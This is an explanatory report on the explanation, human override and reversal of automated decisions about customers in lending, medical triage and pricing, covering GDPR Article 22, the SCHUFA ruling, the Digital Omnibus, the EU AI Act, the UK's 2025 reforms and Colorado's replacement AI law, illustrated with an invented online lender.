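# AI decisions about customers in lending, medical triage and pricing: explanation, human override and reversal

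## What does a company promise when it says AI decisions can be explained, overruled and undone?

Many companies now use software to decide whether a customer gets a loan, how soon a clinician sees them, whether an insurer pays for their operation, or what price appears on their screen. The AI is often a statistical model, built from past customers' records, that turns a new customer's data into a score. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses such a system on people, and it may have bought the system from another firm. An *adverse decision* is a refusal, a worse price or worse terms, or a delay or denial of care.

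Companies that use AI to make decisions about customers often promise that they will explain a decision to the person it affects, that a human can overrule it, and that they can undo it if it was wrong. Different staff keep these promises at different times, and a company can keep one while breaking the other two. Laws differ on which decisions they cover, so the definitions here are working definitions.

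Cost drives much of the automation. Deciding every personal or small-business loan by hand can use up much of what the lender earns on it, according to a World Bank Group note cited in *Can AI promise Egypt's lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?* (2026), from the Egyptian business outlet EnterpriseAM. One Egyptian fintech, Klivvr, expects soon to let AI agents make lending decisions with no human approval, though other executives in that market want to keep a person involved. In the United States the practice is already routine. Upstart (2026), a marketplace that connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported 558,014 loans for the second quarter of 2026, with a fully automated share of 91%, and 574,089 loans for the third quarter, with a share still above 90%. Upstart counts a personal loan as fully automated if it needed no human involvement on Upstart's side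 from the first rate request to the final funding. These figures leave out refusals, which are the decisions people want explained. About one in five rate requests became a loan in the second quarter, but the rest include both refusals and offers that people did not take.

### One application, from data to notice

The example from here on is an online lender that receives 1,000 applications a day and refuses 400 of them, 20 wrongly. Those 20 are 5% of refusals and add up to 7,300 people over a year. One refused applicant has an income of 30,000 a year, spends 40% of it on debt payments, and missed one payment in the past year. All these figures are invented.

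The lender first gathers data from the application form and from a credit bureau, a firm that keeps records of how people borrow and repay. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes the process in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its manual for examiners of credit card lenders. The sequence has not changed much since then. Errors can enter at this first step through no fault of the applicant. The FDIC gives the example of a bank that never reports a customer's credit limit to the bureau. The scoring model may then use the highest balance the customer ever ran up instead, which makes the customer appear closer to the limit than they are and lowers the score.

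The model then turns the data into a score. To build a classic scorecard, a modeller takes a sample of past accounts (the FDIC describes at least 1,000 good and 1,000 bad ones as normal), looks for the characteristics that separate the two groups, and gives points to each possible answer. An applicant's score is the sum of their points. Newer models replace the table of points with something much harder to read, but they still produce a number. That number mostly ranks people against each other, so the lender needs a further step, calibration, to convert it into a probability of default.

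People at the lender then choose a cut-off, the score below which it does not lend, by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the losses they bring. Some lenders have staff judge applications individually when the scores fall within a certain band. Lenders usually apply fixed rules as well as the score. *An approach to integrate generative artificial intelligence into automated credit decision making* (2025) describes a design that combines scores, eligibility rules and profitability measures to approve an application, reject it, or refer it for further analysis.

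The rules can decide an application regardless of the model's score. Suppose the example lender refuses anyone whose debt payments reach 40% of income, and the applicant's do. The missed payment then has nothing to do with the refusal, and a letter that blamed it would be false even if the model counted it heavily.

Last, the lender sends a notice. Open Provenance has published a demonstration letter online that illustrates what a fairly full notice could contain. In it, a fictional applicant learns that an automated scoring system declined her application, that her credit score was 724 against an acceptance threshold of 739, and that two missed and two late payments affected the score. Each payment has a record number, so she could in principle check it.

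### What makes a refusal wrong

"Wrong" can mean several things here, and a fair amount of confusion comes from sliding between them. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate them with a little notation. Write x for the true facts about an applicant and x̃ for the facts on the lender's file. Write p(x) for the real probability that someone with those facts repays, and p̂ for the model's estimate of it. The lender picks a threshold τ, and approves when

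p̂(x̃) > τ.

The lender's policy is to approve an applicant when p(x), the probability of repayment given the true facts x, exceeds a threshold τ. The actual decision can depart from this policy because the file is wrong (x̃ differs from x) or because the model is wrong (p̂ differs from p). Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision *epistemically* correct when it matches what the true facts warrant, and *normatively* correct when it matches whether the person would in fact have repaid. An applicant with a 95% chance of repaying can still lose their job and default, so approving them can be epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

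The 20 wrong refusals in the example are wrong in the epistemic sense, meaning that the lender's own policy would have approved those people given the right facts and a sound estimate. An applicant may also think the policy is too harsh, but correcting the file or the model does not settle that disagreement.

Nobody at the lender can identify the 20, so on the day of the refusal nobody knows whether the example applicant is one of them. A bad approval shows up within months as missed instalments, but a bad refusal is hard to detect because someone who never got the loan can't show that they would have repaid it. Modellers make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved, which the FDIC's manual calls "reject inferencing". The applicant is therefore often the only person able to notice the mistake.

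### Where the three promises attach

The lender sends the explanation with the notice but has to assemble it from every earlier step. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a loan. The applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it found. A general description of how the system works would not give the applicant this information.

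The *principal reasons* for a refusal are the main factors that counted against the person. They are easy to find if a fixed rule caused the refusal. If a model caused it, someone has to extract them, commonly in one of two ways. *Feature attribution* divides the model's score among its inputs, such as the applicant's debt and missed payment. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For the example applicant, it might be that debt payments at 35% of income would have led to approval. An explanation is *faithful* if the factors it names drove the model's output. A company that bought its model may struggle to check this because, as the FDIC notes, vendors sometimes won't share key formulas or code.

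That counterfactual also suggests that the applicant could reduce yearly debt payments from 12,000 to 10,500. Steps like this are called *recourse* if the person can really take them. To *contest* a decision is to challenge it and give one's side. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse takes the decision as correct and asks the applicant to change, while contesting starts from the possibility that the decision was incorrect and asks the lender to change it. Advice to pay off debt is little use to an applicant whose record shows a missed payment that never happened.

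In *human review* a person examines one decision, and in an *override* the reviewer replaces the machine's outcome with another. Review can happen before the outcome takes effect, as when staff look at borderline scores, or after the notice, when the applicant asks for it. The ICO calls the earlier review "human involvement" and the later one "human intervention", and warns against confusing them.

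The promise that a decision can be undone applies after the outcome and covers more than the other two. *Recoverability*, a design goal rather than a legal term, is the ability to reverse a wrong decision and repair its effects. *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, calls for mechanisms by which people can override, repair or decommission an AI system that causes undue harm. These mechanisms act on the system, and repairing a lending model does not by itself help the applicants it has already wrongly refused. Under the OECD's voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a company that caused harm should also try to restore the affected people to the situation they would have been in without the harm. If the fault lay in the model, it probably harmed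 more applicants than the one who complained, so the lender needs a *look-back*, a search of past decisions for everyone the same fault harmed.

### Credit, care and prices

Credit decisions include refusals and terms (the interest rate, the amount and the credit limit). They fit the sequence above closely, so a loan serves as the running example. Medical triage and pricing decisions fit it less well.

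Medical triage means ranking patients by how urgently they need care. A decision on health cover determines whether an insurer will pay for a treatment, and it may come before the treatment takes place. Hospitals usually handle triage and insurers decide on cover, so one patient can face both decisions, with separate files and appeal routes. Triage gives the patient a place in a queue. The patient may wait longer without receiving a refusal or a letter, and may never learn that a model was involved. Overriding a triage decision to move one patient up also moves others down.

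An individual price is one that a company sets for a particular person using data about that person, so a fare that rises for everybody when demand rises doesn't count. The line between individual pricing and credit is blurry, because lenders routinely charge riskier borrowers more. But the FDIC's manual also describes "revenue scoring", which goes beyond risk and ranks customers by how much money they will bring in. It adds that card issuers tend to raise rates for people who show little loyalty to the product. Personalised prices often lack the notice step, and customers have no obvious reason to suspect that others see a different price.

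### When a person signs the decision

A *solely automated decision* is one taken without meaningful human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a companion page of draft guidance on UK data protection law. One example of a solely automated decision is a bank's algorithm deciding in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit, with a person looking at the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. If a manager looks through an employee's attendance data and then decides whether to issue a warning, the decision does involve a human, even though software flagged the lateness.

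For human involvement to be real, the ICO expects the person to assess the case before the decision takes effect, consider the data behind it, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. This applies to every case, so spot checks don't qualify. *Nominal review* is review by someone who lacks the time, information, authority or incentive to override the decision. If the example lender gave all 400 daily refusals to one employee with an eight-hour day, each file would get 72 seconds, even without breaks. The employee could sign every letter, and the model would still have made the decisions. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, warned in its comments on the ICO's draft that rules for solely automated decisions leave a loophole if a human merely presses a button. The ICO's criteria seem to exclude that kind of review, but the applicant gets the same signed letter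 whether or not the review was real.

A reviewer with the time and authority to overrule an AI decision may still fail to do so because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence indicates it is wrong.

A decision is also harder to explain when a person really makes it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that when a person has the final say, the applicant needs to understand how that person used the model's recommendation as well. A list of the factors behind the score would then explain only part of the decision.

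### Why the promises depend on each other

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) says that a job candidate who is told only that an opaque system rejected them "has nothing to challenge". The same is true of loan applicants. Suppose the example applicant's missed payment is a bureau error. If the letter mentions the missed payment, the applicant can send a bank statement the same evening. If the letter cites "our lending criteria", the applicant doesn't know that the bureau's record matters, and the error stays there for the next lender to use. Under the standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the applicant can trigger a review with evidence of a serious possibility of error, which a bank statement would easily provide.

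The statement then has to reach someone who can act on it. A reviewer who is only allowed to rerun the same model on the same file will get the same refusal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes testing whether the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. A company could meet the first requirement with a well-designed web form and still fail the others.

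If reviewers regularly overrule the system when people complain, the ICO notes, the system itself may have a fault. In the example, that pattern would be the lender's first real clue to the other people among the 20 who never complained. The lender can investigate their cases only if it kept a record of the data, score, cut-off and rules behind each refusal, which is much the same record that a proper explanation needs.

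A company may overrule a decision too late to undo the harm. If an applicant wanted a loan for a deposit on a flat and the lender reverses its refusal after six weeks, the flat may have gone to someone else. In medicine the loss can be worse, because a later approval can't make up for the weeks in which an illness progressed. A price is the easiest to put right, because refunding the difference repairs nearly all of the harm, provided the customer finds out.

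## What do European Union and United Kingdom law require?

In the European Union, the example lender would have to comply with two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits what organisations may do with people's data, and its Article 22 covers decisions made by software alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. The United Kingdom kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the Union, and in February 2026 it replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules. The Union has been loosening its rules too. It has postponed much of the AI Act, and its institutions are working on a change to Article 22.

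### The rule in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the example lender's 400 daily refusals fall under the rule if nobody looks at them. The rule would still apply if the lender used a spreadsheet instead of AI to automatically refuse everyone whose debt payments reach 40% of income.

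A company may nevertheless take such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain its own safeguards. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, which require suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This restriction will affect hospitals and health insurers much more often than lenders.

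A company must answer a request for human intervention within a month, but it can take two more months if the request is complex. That is too slow for an applicant who needs a deposit for a flat.

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "necessary". If deciding one application by hand takes 20 minutes (an invented figure, like the others in the example), the lender would need about 42 full-time employees to decide all 1,000 applications a day, or about 17 if software approved the good ones and people decided only the refusals. The lender could therefore use people, at a cost, so it is unclear whether automation is necessary. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018 favour a narrow reading, under which a company can't call automation necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. The lender would reply that customers expect an answer in minutes and that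 17 salaries would make small loans more expensive. The argument matters because lenders have few other legal grounds for automating the decision, and consent is a shaky one when the applicant has to give it to get the loan.

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR also require a company to tell people that it takes solely automated decisions about them, to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles a person to the same information on request, along with a copy of their data. These duties apply "at least" to solely automated decisions, so a company whose staff take the final decision can argue that it owes much less. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), the Court of Justice considered how much detail a refused borrower can demand, which the new Consumer Credit Directive also addresses.

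### When the score is the decision

Companies could easily avoid Article 22 if they could split a decision in two. A credit bureau could calculate the score and deny that it decides anything, and an employee at the lender could then turn the score into a refusal. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this arrangement in December 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21).

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA passed it information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, she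 sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The Court read "decision" broadly. According to the Wiesbaden court, an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Its main argument was that the applicant would otherwise have no way to get the logic behind her score, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the bank didn't have the logic.

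The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it. Until then, companies could argue that the words "the right not to be subject to" required the individual to object. After *SCHUFA*, a lender without a valid exception breaks the law with every automated refusal, even if nobody complains.

A credit bureau in SCHUFA's position therefore needs its own exception. The contract exception is hard to apply because the applicant wants a contract with the bank and often has none with the bureau. The remaining options are consent or an authorising law, and the Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German provision on scoring qualified as such a law.

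The ruling sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A lender that refuses everyone below a certain bureau score is surely covered, but one that feeds the score into its own model as one of thirty inputs may not be. The example lender buys data from the bureau and calculates the score itself, so the bureau probably makes no decision, and the remaining question is whether the lender's own employee makes one. The ruling was about a score from an outside company, but the concern behind it applies equally to an employee who signs 400 refusals a day.

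### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would replace Article 22's right "not to be subject to" an automated decision with a statement that a significant decision may rest solely on automated processing, but only in the three situations already allowed today. It would also make the contract exception apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

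The second change matters more for the lender. The fact that its 17 hypothetical employees could do the work would no longer count against automation. The lender would still have to show that the decision itself is necessary for the contract, which is easy for a credit check, and it would still have to offer the applicant human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

In *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects to the first change. It describes the present rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, and criticises the Commission for moving away from that ban to make automated decisions easier. The objection is fair about the direction of the change, but the wording "only where" still prohibits such decisions in all other cases, and arguably expresses the holding in *SCHUFA* better than the language of a right does.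 A permissive opening sentence might still change how courts treat doubtful cases, since judges tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly.

The Commission's main argument for the package is legal certainty. At present, a company that wants to automate a loan decision can't be sure that a regulator will accept the automation as necessary, and two national regulators may disagree. The Commission also maintained that the package would preserve existing standards of protection. Companies that already rely on the contract exception to automate decisions would mostly gain a clearer legal basis for doing so.

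The proposal then went to the Council of the European Union, where member state governments negotiate. The Council's first compromise draft, in February 2026, dropped the change, to the relief of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. An amended version of the change came back later in the spring. In the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 21 May, Article 22 again opens with the right "not to be subject to" an automated decision. The three exceptions follow in the same paragraph, and the three safeguards (human intervention, a chance to put one's view, and a chance to contest the decision) come next, with their substance unchanged. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, has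 the same structure.

The May compromise text keeps the Commission's point about necessity, however. Recital 38 provides that a company may automate a decision even though a human could also take it, and that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* highlights a different part of the recital, which now affirms the individual's right. An applicant's lawyer would cite that right, while the lender's lawyer would cite the sentence on decisions a human could also take.

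A recital is an explanatory passage that can influence how courts read a law but does not bind them as an article does. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports reform of the GDPR but regrets that what remains of the Commission's changes has "largely migrated into recitals" and guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of national regulators. The example lender would be safe on the point about necessity if the final article contains it. If it appears only in a recital, a regulator could still tell the lender to have people handle its refusals, and the lender would have a reasonable argument against this but no guarantee of winning.

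Cyprus, which chaired the Council until the end of June, defended its caution in general terms. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency Note* (2026), circulated on 11 June, argues that simplification should not substantively change the GDPR's core principles, and that more far-reaching changes could create legal uncertainty without clear benefits. It also records that many governments were uneasy because the proposal had no impact assessment. The note's list of simplifications in the compromise, which range from data breach deadlines to cookies, does not include automated decisions. Cyprus seems to have regarded its version of Article 22 as more or less the existing law.

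The member states agreed their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026, under Ireland's presidency. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. Nor does the summary of the GDPR changes in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The June wording is therefore a good guide to the governments' position but not a certain one, because Ireland reopened other parts of the text. According to the European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), a clause on using personal data for AI, which Cyprus had moved to a recital in May, returned to the articles in September.

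The European Parliament must also agree, and by late October it had not adopted a position. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports an assessment by noyb, Max Schrems's privacy group, that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have defended the status quo and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Heads of government had asked for a deal on all such packages before the end of 2026, which looks optimistic. Until a new text takes effect, the existing Article 22 and *SCHUFA* apply in full.

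Two less noticed parts of the package also affect refused applicants. The Commission would let a company reject or charge for an access request if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company could raise this objection against an applicant who asks for their file to dispute a refusal, because the applicant's purpose is to get the loan. The Council of the European Union's June draft narrows the ground to requests made with an abusive intention, which the company must demonstrate. The draft also exempts some small businesses, typically a craftsman dealing with a client, from telling customers what they already know about how the business uses their data, but the exemption doesn't cover businesses that make solely automated decisions.

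### The AI Act and the duty to keep people in charge

Unlike the GDPR rule, which depends on whether a person took part in the decision, the AI Act depends mainly on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 5, on essential services, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, with an express exception for fraud detection. It also includes systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, systems that rank emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage patients in emergency care, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and public healthcare.

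The list leaves out much that customers might expect it to cover, including car insurers and online shops that set individual prices. The health insurance entry covers how insurers price policies and assess customers' risk, so a private insurer's refusal to pay for one operation does not obviously fall under it. A system that prioritises patients for routine specialist appointments isn't emergency triage, though it may count as high-risk by another route if it is a medical device.

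A company can avoid the high-risk label for a listed system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles individuals, as credit scoring does. Under the Act's preamble, systems that only execute rules written by people do not count as AI. The example lender's fixed rule on debt payments is therefore probably not AI, although the scoring model used alongside it is.

Two articles of the EU AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider, the firm that builds the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must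 also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them.

These duties concern the system in general. An applicant can't use Article 14 of the AI Act to demand that somebody review their refusal, and a lender could comply with it by having a well-trained team watch approval rates and sample some cases. Article 26 does not mention time, though a regulator could reasonably treat 72 seconds a file as a lack of "support". What regulators accept as real review depends on practice as much as on law. Good oversight under Article 14 does not take a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR unless that oversight extends to the individual case.

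### A right to an explanation when a person signs

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right that the GDPR does not. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if a deployer based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

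Article 86 of the EU AI Act is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer reads the file, sees a poor score and refuses after real thought, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, and on a strict reading neither does the right to learn the logic under Article 15. Article 86 still requires the lender to explain both how the score entered into the refusal and what else counted, which could include the officer's own view of a missed payment. This also removes some of the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, since the reviewer's signature would no longer spare the lender an explanation.

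The Article 86 right to an explanation has several limits. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will usually take precedence for solely automated decisions. It entitles the person only to an explanation, so an applicant who learns that the officer relied on a mistaken record has to use the GDPR's right to correct data, or complain to the lender or a regulator. The Act's fines for deployers who breach Article 26 do not expressly cover Article 86, which leaves penalties largely to national law. If a person signs a refusal based on the fixed rule, Article 22 of the GDPR does not help the applicant because the decision was not solely automated, and Article 86 probably does not help because the rule was not AI.

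### Which AI Act duties already apply

Most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came from the AI part of the omnibus package. For systems listed in Annex III, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers, so Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to Annex III systems until then.

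On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. It is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not cover, and Article 113 sets that date for every provision it doesn't list separately. Anyone can check whether Annex III lists a credit scoring system. A refused applicant could already write to the lender to ask for an explanation.

The structure of the Act supports the opposite reading. Article 86 concerns a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6, the provision in Section 1 that makes a listed system high-risk, has not yet started to apply. On that view, no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027, so the right cannot yet apply to one. There is also a practical argument for this reading, because a lender that bought its model needs the builder's documentation to explain it, and the builder does not have to supply that documentation until the postponed duties begin.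 The 2024 Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly, and a lender could argue that this exempts its existing model from Article 86 too.

The first reading fits the text better, since a legislator that wanted to postpone Chapter IX could have listed it. A court may still prefer the second, because under the first, people gain a right to an explanation 16 months before Article 26 requires lenders to tell them that a high-risk system was involved. A lender that can already explain its refusals loses little by answering requests for explanations now.

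Supporters of the postponement argued that companies could not comply in time. The technical standards meant to make the Act's broad requirements testable were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce them. A lender that guessed at the standards might have had to rebuild its controls a year later. Critics replied that the delay rewards companies that did not prepare and harms the people affected by the systems. In the example, 20 wrong refusals a day over the 487 days of the delay would affect 9,740 people. The postponed duties would not have protected all of them, and perhaps not most, but without monitoring and logs a lender is less likely to find out why it refused them.

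### The United Kingdom's new rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with some exceptions. The new articles allow these decisions with safeguards, but keep a prohibition for sensitive data.

Article 22A keeps the old test for a significant effect and treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. In judging whether involvement was meaningful, a company must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. This requirement reflects the problem in *SCHUFA*, a judgment that UK courts may consider but need not follow. The more a refusal rests on a score, the harder it is to claim that the employee who issued it was meaningfully involved.

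A UK lender using ordinary data no longer has to show that automating a decision is necessary for a contract or that the applicant consented. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but it can rely on its own legitimate interests if these outweigh the applicant's. The Act rules out only one basis, a new list of "recognised" interests, such as preventing crime, that companies can normally rely on without weighing them against the individual's interests.

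Article 22C requires a company to provide four safeguards for every significant decision of this type. It must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The duty to give information applies to decisions already taken about that person, whereas Article 13 of the EU's GDPR mostly concerns what a company must announce when it collects the data. On paper, an applicant refused in the UK therefore has a clearer claim to hear about their own case than one refused in the EU, who has to request the information under Article 15.

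Article 22B sets a stricter rule for significant decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health records. A company can't leave such a decision to software alone unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision. The second is that the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, and the decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorised by law. A health insurer that wants software alone to refuse cover based on medical records faces roughly the same restrictions as before, as does a hospital that lets software alone decide who waits.

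Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on which arrangements count as meaningful human involvement, which decisions count as significant, and what further safeguards companies must provide. Parliament must approve these regulations but can't amend them. The regime could therefore become stricter or looser without a new Act.

The government argued that the old exceptions were narrow and unclear, and that they discouraged companies from automating decisions that software makes quickly and consistently. On this view, a lender had to justify automation as necessary even though its customers wanted it anyway, and because the safeguards remain, people lose little except a formality. This is fairly persuasive for lending, because most lenders also automate under the EU's contract exception and owe the applicant almost the same three safeguards after the decision.

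Critics answered that the safeguards work only for people who use them. If one in ten of the 20 applicants whom the example lender wrongly refuses each day complains, two get human intervention and the other 18 go elsewhere or give up. A rule that makes the company justify automation beforehand protects those 18 as well, at least if a regulator enforces it. The looser rule also applies well beyond lending, including to uses where it was hard to show that automation was necessary for a contract and where the old rule might have stopped a company altogether.

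Much now depends on the ICO. In 2026 it published detailed draft guidance on these articles for consultation, and the draft's case-by-case tests for meaningful involvement are considerably more demanding than the text of Article 22A. Those tests don't bind a court. But if the final version keeps them, a UK lender will find it hard to avoid the four safeguards by adding a reviewer, and may well conclude that it is cheaper to admit that the software decides and to build a decent complaints process.

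## What do the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general federal law that gives people a right to an explanation or human review of automated decisions. The Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments, so a refused borrower can't invoke it against a private lender. Companies' duties come from laws on particular industries and, increasingly, from the states. Lenders, for example, must give reasons for refusing credit, and health insurers must hear appeals. New duties start in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027. Brazil, China, South Korea and the Canadian province of Quebec each have a provision on automated decisions in a privacy law. These rules differ most in whether people keep their rights when an employee takes part in the decision.

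### Colorado's second attempt

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It would have required companies that use AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess their systems every year. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the AI industry and then the White House attacked the breadth of these duties. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, so the 2024 law never took effect.

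The replacement drops all of those duties. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) adds that companies no longer have to report to the state's attorney general within 90 days. A yearly assessment might have found some of the example lender's 20 wrong daily refusals without a complaint. Under the new Act, the lender has to reconsider a refusal only if the applicant reads a notice and asks. Jones Walker nonetheless expects some of the remaining duties to be harder to carry out than the old ones, because they apply to each individual decision.

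### When the Colorado Act applies

The Act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when a technology that processes personal data "materially influences" such a decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending.

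Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that the Colorado Act covers a company even if a person checks every output before deciding. The example lender's applicants would therefore have the same rights whether an employee signed each refusal after 72 seconds or a loan officer spent 20 minutes on the file, as long as the score played a real part in the decision. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Colorado Act isn't limited to AI, so it probably covers the lender's fixed rule on debt payments too.

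It is less clear what happens when the loan officer would have refused the applicant anyway. The attorney general's department, which writes the detailed rules, addressed this in a draft of 6 October, described in Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). If the officer saw the score and the decision matched it, the draft would presume that the score materially influenced the decision. The lender could rebut this by showing that the officer independently analysed substantial primary evidence, or that officers sometimes decide against the score. Internal instructions to treat the score as authoritative would count against the lender.

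The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wanted the department to narrow the presumption to the test in the statute. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), some speakers at a public hearing on 26 October argued that the test should be whether the decision-maker relied on the output, since a person and a machine can reach the same answer independently. They can, but only the lender can show how its officer reached the answer, so it makes sense for the lender to carry the burden of proof. A lender that can't prove independence owes the applicant some information and possibly a second look, which is a modest consequence if a borderline case is judged wrongly.

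The rules the department adopted on 19 November still appear to be broad. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output may materially influence a decision if the person deciding reviews it or if the company uses it to filter the information that person sees. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. Someone who already has a loan could therefore use the Act if software refuses them a repayment plan.

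The Act refers to health care but hardly applies to medical decisions. It exempts hospitals, health insurers and others covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make decisions about jobs. They only have to tell patients in general terms that they use advanced technologies, but must disclose more when the technology helps decide who gets financial assistance. The Act also treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate law on insurers' algorithms.

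A worse price counts as an adverse outcome under the Act only if it is materially less favourable than the terms for "similarly situated consumers" and reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access to the service. If the example lender offers a loan at 29% interest to someone whose peers pay 12%, and the applicant can't afford the repayments, that probably qualifies. An extra percentage point probably doesn't. The lender might reply that an applicant with a lower score is not similarly situated. If the attorney general accepts that argument even when the applicant disputes the score, this part of the Act will protect few borrowers. It doesn't cover ordinary shopping.

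### What a refused applicant can demand in Colorado

Before using the technology, the lender must tell people about it, which it can do with a prominent notice or link near the application form. If the lender refuses an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language, explain the applicant's rights, and offer a simple way to find out more. On request, the applicant can learn the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used.

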